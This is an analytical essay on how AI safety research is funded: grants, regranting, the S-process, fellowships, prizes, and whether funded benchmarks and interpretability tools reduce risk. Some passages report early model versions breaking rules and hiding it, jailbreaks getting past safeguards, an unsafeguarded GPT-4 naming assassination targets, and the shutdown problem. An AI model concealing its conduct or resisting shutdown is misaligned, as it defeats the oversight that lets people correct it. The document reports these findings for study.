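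Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up work on the mathematical theory of alignment, together with careful experiments. It argues that universities and small nonprofits do relevant work but can't keep pace with developers, who have more resources and quicker feedback. It plans to bring researchers from several fields into close contact and give them plenty of computing power, which a competition with 60 separate winners can't easily do.

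The grant consists of $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the team needs. Making the second part conditional limits the loss if Resolution can't hire enough people. The $52 million doesn't depend on whether the research succeeds, which would be very hard to judge so early.

The same $160 million would have funded about 280 projects at the Alignment Project's average award of £450,000, using the exchange rate in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But reviewers shortlisted only 101 applicants in that competition, so Coefficient couldn't have spent all of it there without accepting much weaker proposals. A larger second round might attract more good proposals, but not within six weeks.

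Resolution hasn't had time to produce results that would settle the argument. Where it finds its staff matters, since it pays well above academic and nonprofit rates. A theorist who comes from a developer's product team adds to alignment research. But a theorist from a university alignment group was already doing that research and may only do it better at Resolution, so counting the whole payroll as new research would overstate the gain.

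Coefficient can move even faster. In its September 2026 account of its AI and biosecurity work, it reports approving $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Having so few approvers loses less than one might expect, because reviewers agree poorly about strong proposals. But when a funder decides quickly and in private, it doesn't compare the proposal with rival ones, including those from people it has never met.

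### Letting other people choose

A funder that can't judge many small grants can give money to people who will, which is called regranting. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy for regranting. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it lacks the capacity to evaluate applications from everyone, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. The four grants listed there all went to university researchers, in Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and Zurich. A nomination takes none of the researcher's time, but researchers whom no nominator knows can't get a grant this way. FAR.AI says it plans to hold open calls too.

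Manifund gives its regrantors more freedom by letting each decide alone, and it makes every grant public. In 2025 it made 234 grants with a staff of one, slightly more grants than Coefficient's published AI safety list shows. They totaled about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each. The staff figure excludes the regrantors' own time. Some researchers also prefer regranting to a full-time grantmaking job. One critic of Coefficient's technical choices sent it the names of about ten people with a better grasp of the hard parts of alignment, and reported that many wouldn't leave research but would be interested in regranting.

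The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money using the S-process, as does Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next sum of money would do at each organisation, and the estimate normally falls as the organisation gets more. The evaluators then take turns giving to whichever organisation they estimate would do the most good with the next sum.

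In this invented example, two evaluators each direct $300,000 in steps of $100,000. The table shows how they value the first, second and third $100,000 that each organisation receives, whoever gives it.

| Organisation | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 5, 1 |
| Policy group | 5, 3, 1 | 8, 6, 3 |
| Training course | 7, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

A starts with the laboratory (10), and B gives to the policy group (8). A then gives to the training course (7), because another $100,000 for the laboratory is worth only 6. B gives to the policy group again (6), A returns to the laboratory (6), and B finishes with the policy group (3). In total, the policy group receives $300,000, the laboratory $200,000 and the course $100,000.

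If all three had instead asked for $300,000 in an ordinary competition and a panel had averaged the two evaluators' scores, the laboratory and the policy group would have won all the money and the course would have received nothing. The S-process funded the course because one evaluator thought highly of it. This method is useful when reviewers disagree and a few unusual projects might be worth far more than the rest.

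Evaluators can cheat by misreporting their values. If A pretends to see no value in the laboratory, B pays for it, and each organisation ends up with $200,000. The total rises from 32 to 35 by A's real values but falls from 33 to 31 by B's. Mowshowitz agrees that people can game the process to some extent, but thinks others would notice. That may be true in a small group whose members expect to work together again, but it may be less true as more donors join.

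### Paying for people, results and speed

Fellowships have the best figures of any method here, but it is easy to read too much into them. Open Philanthropy first funded what became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 to a project that some students were running on the side to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The program now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

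That rate would be impressive for a competition, but it doesn't measure how many MATS participants would have worked in safety without the program. MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and many of them had probably decided on the career before applying. Estimating the program's effect would require following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even if 60% of those also ended up in safety, MATS would have added 20 people for every 100 it trained, which might still be a very good use of the money.

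Developers' fellowships are narrower. OpenAI's gives fellows no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security, so it doesn't solve the access problem. It does accept people without academic credentials, whom university-led competitions usually exclude.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 between 2022 and 2023 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven entries won the lowest class of award, and nobody won the larger ones. The sponsor therefore kept most of its money, which is an advantage over a grant, and researchers got 11 new test sets. Other researchers later found that still larger models did better again on several of the tasks, so those failures were less lasting than they had seemed.

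Prizes are harder to run when nobody can say what a solution would look like. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for a contest on the shutdown problem, the worry that an AI system pursuing a goal will have a reason to stop people switching it off. Entrants submitted ideas for designing or training systems that avoid this problem. Judges have to decide whether such ideas would work, much as a grant panel does. Entrants also have to pay for their own work, which suits a theorist with a salary better than someone who needs to hire an engineer.

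Rapid grants have the most direct evidence of what would have happened without the funding, but it comes from Covid-19 research. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in 2020. The application took less than half an hour, and at first they promised decisions within 48 hours. In their survey of recipients, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months.

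People who hope for another grant have a reason to be generous in such a survey. Conditions in 2020 also favoured the programme, because working laboratories were eager to switch to one urgent subject and the usual funders were slow. AI safety has had quick funders for years, so a new one probably makes less difference. The finding still fits the NIH evidence in one respect, in that many scientists were already close to the topic but lacked immediate funding.

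### Two funds that left a record

The FTX Future Fund tried three funding methods within the same few months, for AI safety and several other causes. It reported in June 2022 that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Method | Grants | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69, from more than 1,700 applications | about $26m | $380,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | about $31m | $185,000 |
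| Staff-led grants | 25 | about $73m | $2.9m |

The staff put more than half the money into 25 grants they arranged themselves and rejected 96% of applicants to the open call. This might mean that the call attracted poor proposals, or equally that a small staff with a lot of money to give away quickly found it easier to make large grants to people they knew. The fund collapsed with its parent exchange five months later, so it never compared what the three groups of grants achieved.

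Nuño Sempere did look at outcomes, but only for one method, choosing grants from applications. In 2021 he reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made this way in 2018 and 2019, mostly small ones to individuals and new projects. He judged that 11 had gone at least as well as the fund had hoped and six had gone worse. He couldn't find enough information about the other six.

Open Philanthropy rated about a third of the projects in the 2015 Future of Life Institute round clearly good, compared with roughly half in Sempere's review. The two shares are hard to compare because the reviews used different standards and neither looked at rejected applicants. Still, Sempere, a careful outside reviewer, judged that small grants chosen from whoever applied did respectably, which counts against the idea that only hand-picked grants work.

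### New open calls in 2026

While Coefficient was moving staff away from its governance call, other funders were opening new ones. One of these, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), addressed a gap that Coefficient had listed. It offered about $10 million, with help from Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries such as Japan, France and Canada can make AI safer. Astralis invited researchers, writers, builders and meeting organisers to apply, and estimated that the first form would take less than an hour. Julian Hazell, who helped draft the call, had just left Coefficient's governance team. If the call attracts strong applicants from countries that few groups cover, Coefficient moved away from its own call too early. The deadline was 23 October, and decisions may take up to eight weeks.

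Lightcone Commons changed the S-process to deal with the strain that Mowshowitz described. Applicants have to answer only four questions, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know nothing about. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that passes through them, which pays them for their time but also rewards them for giving more.

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for ambitious safety organisations. Anyone can express interest through a public form, including people whose ideas aren't on Coefficient's list. But in *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient says it expects many of its most promising leads to come from paid scouts, referrals and events, and that the form is meant to reach founders it would otherwise miss. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient offers $200,000 to $2 million for up to 18 months to test an idea,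 and far larger sums later if the idea goes well. Founders can ask for more funding after three months, without waiting for a new round.

Tailwind could provide the comparison that the field lacks. Coefficient would need to record whether each founder came through a scout, a referral or the public form, then ask outside reviewers to rate the projects two years later without telling them how each founder was found. Scouted founders will probably have better track records at the start, so the reviewers would have to compare people with similar experience. The results could help Coefficient decide how much staff time to spend on each route.

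As the large funders move to bigger grants, they leave room for others to fund small projects. Coefficient suggested in its governance call that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications at any time. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database for donors, whose founders want to serve the many projects that are too small or too early for the large funders. Last summer they opened a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000. These small grants are likely to matter most to newcomers, who can use a first project to find out whether to switch to AI safety work.

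### When each method looks better

The choice of method depends a good deal on how well the funder knows the researchers. If the funder is confident in a researcher, a competition wastes that person's time and delays the work, and a large grant with later payments tied to hiring is a reasonable choice. If the right person could be a cryptographer in Seoul whom nobody at the foundation has met, an open call or a network of regrantors in several countries has a much better chance of finding them. Headhunting falls in between, since recruiters can look beyond their own contacts but usually end up with people who already have a public record.

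The best method also depends on how clearly the funder can describe the work. A prize suits a problem with an answer that anyone can check, such as a working attack on a safeguard. For a defined problem that needs years of salaries, a narrow call is the cheapest thing to try first, and it makes sense to start headhunting if the call fails. Where nobody knows what the problem is, as in much of alignment theory, the funder can pay a good group to work it out or make many small grants to people who disagree with one another. A funder with enough money should probably do both, but the FTX and Sempere figures don't show how to split the money.

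Speed favours competitions less often than it should, though this is partly the funders' doing.

| Grant or round | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Coefficient, Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation |
| Coefficient, Resolution | 6 weeks from first conversation |
| Astralis, open call | up to 8 weeks from application |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | about 2 months from the deadline, as planned |
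| OpenAI, safety fellowship | up to 12 weeks from the deadline |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main 2026 round | about 5 months from the deadline |

The two fastest entries don't include the time Coefficient had already spent getting to know the field. An open call can be nearly as quick if it takes applications all year, uses a short form and lets one person approve grants. A call with a single deadline and a panel is inherently slow, which is a serious drawback in a field where an experiment can go out of date in six months.

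For a large funder, the clearest disadvantage of competitions is staff time, because someone has to read 800 applications to make 60 grants. A small funder, such as one person with $5 million, can't run a headhunting operation but can write a good two-page call and hire a dozen evaluators for a month. If Coefficient is giving away a billion dollars a year with too few grantmakers, it may get more from paying several such people to run calls than from running another large one itself.

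## Whether funded results are used and whether they lower risk

A grant can lower the risk of catastrophe only if somebody acts on the results. Developers publish a system card with most new models, which describes the tests they ran and sometimes credits outside research. Government testers publish similar reports. Readers can use these documents to trace a few grants most of the way from the award to any effect on risk.

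### A hacking test paid for through an open call

Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $2,937,000 for a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, to measure how well AI agents can hack. The grant came through a request for proposals for tests of how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024.

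The benchmark, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), appeared a month later. It contains 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models at the time solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

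Governments adopted Cybench within months. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, ran it on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model in October 2024. The model solved 32.5% of the tasks, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. CAISI later used Cybench to compare a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking (40%), with OpenAI's GPT-5 (73.5%). Anthropic also reported that its models' Cybench results doubled in the six months before Claude Sonnet 4.5.

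Zhang and colleagues meant Cybench to stay relevant "for years to come", but it lasted about 20 months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic could run, on every attempt, and the company judged the benchmark no longer informative enough. The scores were also less reliable because answers to some of the tasks are online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution, and one in which an earlier OpenAI model had.

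The grant was probably only partly responsible for the paper. The paper lists Open Philanthropy as a funder, but it came out with 40 working tasks a month after the award, so the team had almost certainly done most of the work already. The money may have mattered more for the group's later work, such as BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark that puts a dollar value on what AI attackers and defenders can do.

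It's also hard to find a decision that Cybench changed. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn against taking their results as a sign that any system is safe to release. The American testers also found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, worked in most cases. The institutes shared their first findings with Anthropic before the company released the model. Releasing it may have been reasonable for a model with modest hacking skills, but the test didn't prevent the release. When Anthropic did hold a model back, by giving Mythos Preview only to selected users, it had judged the model's hacking ability mainly on real software, not on competition puzzles.

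### A method for reading a model's internals

The second case moved faster. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. On three tests with models trained to keep a secret, the oracles did at least about as well as the best existing methods that look inside a model. However, they often guess wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence.

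Adam Karvonen worked on the paper as a MATS fellow, and Coefficient Giving's grants supported two co-authors, James Chua and Owain Evans. Evans had also won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015. Four months after the paper came out, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview used "activation verbalizers", which put a model's activations into words, and cited the paper's method as related.

The uptake was probably less quick than it looks. Three of the co-authors had run the paper's experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5, whose internals aren't public, so Anthropic must have been involved before the paper came out. It may also have been developing its own version at the same time. The case is better evidence for working with a developer from the start than for publishing a paper and hoping a developer uses it.

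Anthropic's assessment shows what such methods can contribute. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it. The model's written reasoning sometimes left its intentions unclear, but its internals showed patterns associated with concealment. Anthropic changed the model's training in response to these incidents, and it found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Because the company used several interpretability methods, it's hard to say how much the verbalizers helped. The company also acknowledged that its automated audits hadn't made clear how severe the problem was before it let staff use those early versions.

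### A grant with no visible uptake

Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $1,721,079 over two years for a cybersecurity benchmark led by Yizheng Chen, through the same RFP that funded Cybench. In 2025, Chen's group published SecRepoBench, which tests whether coding agents write secure code. Other researchers have cited it, but it isn't among the cyber benchmarks in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview or in CAISI's comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with other models.

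This doesn't prove that the grant failed. It may have paid for other work, and a company can use a benchmark without announcing it. Credits in system cards are also easy to leave out. Anthropic added a note on what the nonprofit CAIS contributed to one of the biology tests two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. Open Philanthropy could find out more by asking a few developers whether they tried SecRepoBench and, if they dropped it, why.

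| Link | Cybench | Activation oracles | Maryland benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money came through an open competition | Certain | Partly: MATS selects its fellows from applicants; the route of the other grants is unclear | Certain |
| Grant made the research possible | Doubtful for the first paper | Likely, since it paid for people's time | Unknown |
| A developer or government used the result | Certain | Likely, in a related form | No sign |
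| The use changed a decision | No public sign | Possible | No sign |
| The decision lowered catastrophic risk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Open calls can clearly produce tools that governments and developers want, but the evidence that these tools lower risk is much weaker. The public record is also biased in both directions. It understates the benefits because companies publicize their tests more readily than the releases they delayed, and it overstates them because unused benchmarks tend to go unreported.

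### How safety research could raise the risk

Some uses of funded results may do harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that alignment work can prevent accidents but also speed up the development of more capable AI. The standard example is RLHF. It made GPT-4 more useful, so customers were willing to pay more for it, which gave OpenAI more money to develop its next, more capable model. Useful systems also attract rival investors and speed up AI research.

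The same technique can raise a particular danger and then lower it. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and then to refuse harmful requests. An outside tester who tried the version between these two stages, posing as an anti-AI radical, reported that it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which research makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. In an invented example, a developer would earn $1 billion from a model, and the public would gain another $2 billion. A disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and the world as a whole $1 trillion. On average, the developer gains from release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but the world gains only if it's below 0.3%. If safety research cuts the chance from 15% to 5%, the developer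 releases the model, and the world takes on an expected loss of $50 billion for a gain of $3 billion. If the research cuts it to 0.1%, the developer and the public both gain on average.

The example depends on the developer holding the model back at 15%. If competition would have pushed the developer to release it anyway, the cut to 5% is a large gain. Developers have done both, so safety research does the most good when somebody else, such as a licensing authority, can block a release. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing for this reason.

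The usual reply is that safe systems need these methods. A developer can't get a model to obey an instruction to refuse help with a bioweapon if the model doesn't follow instructions in the first place. More ambitious safety techniques also build on RLHF, including training in which one AI system judges another's answers against written principles. As AI agents do more unsupervised work, a company can't sell one that it doesn't trust. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* agrees that safety will become critical to making AI useful, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to rely on this alone.

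Both sides are partly right about whether RLHF was good for the world, but a funder only needs to ask what its grant would add. Companies would have paid for RLHF whatever foundations did, so a grant for that kind of work adds little benefit or harm. Guest and colleagues, who still consider alignment work extremely valuable, suggest that public funders look for work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness, such as detecting unusual behaviour and building model organisms.

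Evaluations raise a similar worry, because people who want to build better hacking agents can use a good test of hacking skill as a target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that releasing Cybench, one such test, might speed up that work. They released it anyway, partly because similar tools were already public and governments needed evidence.

### Benchmarks that mostly measure general ability

A result can also be popular with developers and have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is among safety benchmarks. They gathered the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted average of the tests that best separates the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the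 variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
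| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability, so a developer could raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but its correlation with general ability was 77.7%. The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

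Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one cause of relabelling, since researchers can present capability work as safety work to please a funder. To measure this, they recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general ability, which an RFP could easily require.

With 26 models, two unrelated rankings can show a correlation of nearly 40% in either direction by chance, so the study can't distinguish the weaker figures in the table from zero. A strong link to general ability is appropriate for a test of dangerous skills, like Cybench, because the test is meant to warn people as models improve. The link is a problem when a company presents a score that rises with scale as progress on safety. The improvement may still be real, but a funder doesn't need to pay for something that the next model will bring anyway.

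The study is dated, since its models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are more than two years old and far weaker than current ones. Its broader warning, that a system can score better on safety tests and still be more dangerous, has held up well. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. More capable models can do more harm when they go wrong, and people supervise them less closely. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

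### Whether the results arrive too late

The UK's Alignment Project opened its call in July 2025 and announced the awards in February 2026. In those seven months, before most of the funded work had begun, three companies released eight major models, not counting smaller or specialised versions. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The pace hasn't slowed since. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions three earlier Anthropic system cards, for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Those three and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all came out between April and early June 2026.

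This problem affects benchmarks most. The best agent in *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, succeeded 22% of the time. Ten months later, Mythos Preview reached 83%. In the month CyberGym came out, Open Philanthropy gave Dawn Song of Berkeley, CyberGym's senior researcher, $3.39 million for a benchmark covering every stage of a cyberattack. The grant covers three years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. If the new benchmark lasts only as long as Cybench did, models will master it well before a second three-year grant could run out, so funders should pay for regular updates as well as the first version.

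New tests keep appearing, and Epoch AI points out that two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, again show large gaps between models that looked alike on older benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and the British and American institutes used it to evaluate Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A university team can still produce a test that governments want if the team works quickly.

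Theoretical results should stay useful longer than experimental ones. A proof that a monitoring scheme catches a certain kind of deception applies to any model that meets its assumptions, whatever its size. Future systems may not meet those assumptions, though, and AI may soon find such proofs faster than a grant holder can, which would make an early start less valuable. Ren and colleagues offer a useful test for experiments as well, advising researchers to choose problems that will remain or get worse as models grow and to avoid those that scaling will probably solve.

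Trained people are probably the longest-lasting result of a grant. Evans's 2015 grant was for work on a different subject, but Evans was still in the field to supervise the work on activation oracles. This is one case, and Evans was already committed to the field in 2015, so it can't prove the general point. But it fits an argument that Guest and colleagues discuss, that safety research may become easier later, when researchers can see what dangerous systems look like and have better AI to help them. If so, the best reason to fund a project now may be that it prepares people to do later ones.

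### Whether AI agents help small teams catch up

AI research agents could make up for some of the delay. A professor with two students can now attempt software that once needed a team of engineers, and can use a grant to buy access to the same models that companies sell to everyone. But OpenAI's researchers already spend far more on agents than most grants allow, so the companies gain more if more spending produces more progress.

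Outsiders also get the strongest tools late and with restrictions. The tests in *ExploitGym* (2026) were run under special programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for advanced machine learning that could help a rival train frontier models, and that many biology questions go to a weaker model. These rules have sensible aims, but a safety researcher studying how training changes a model, or how to stop it from helping with a pathogen, could easily run into them.

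All this evidence is indirect, but I think agents probably help small teams do more than before while the companies' lead still grows. A funder could cheaply measure how much agents help small teams by randomly splitting its winners into two groups. One group would get a large budget for agents at the start, and the other would get the same budget a year later. The funder could then compare what the two groups finished during that year.
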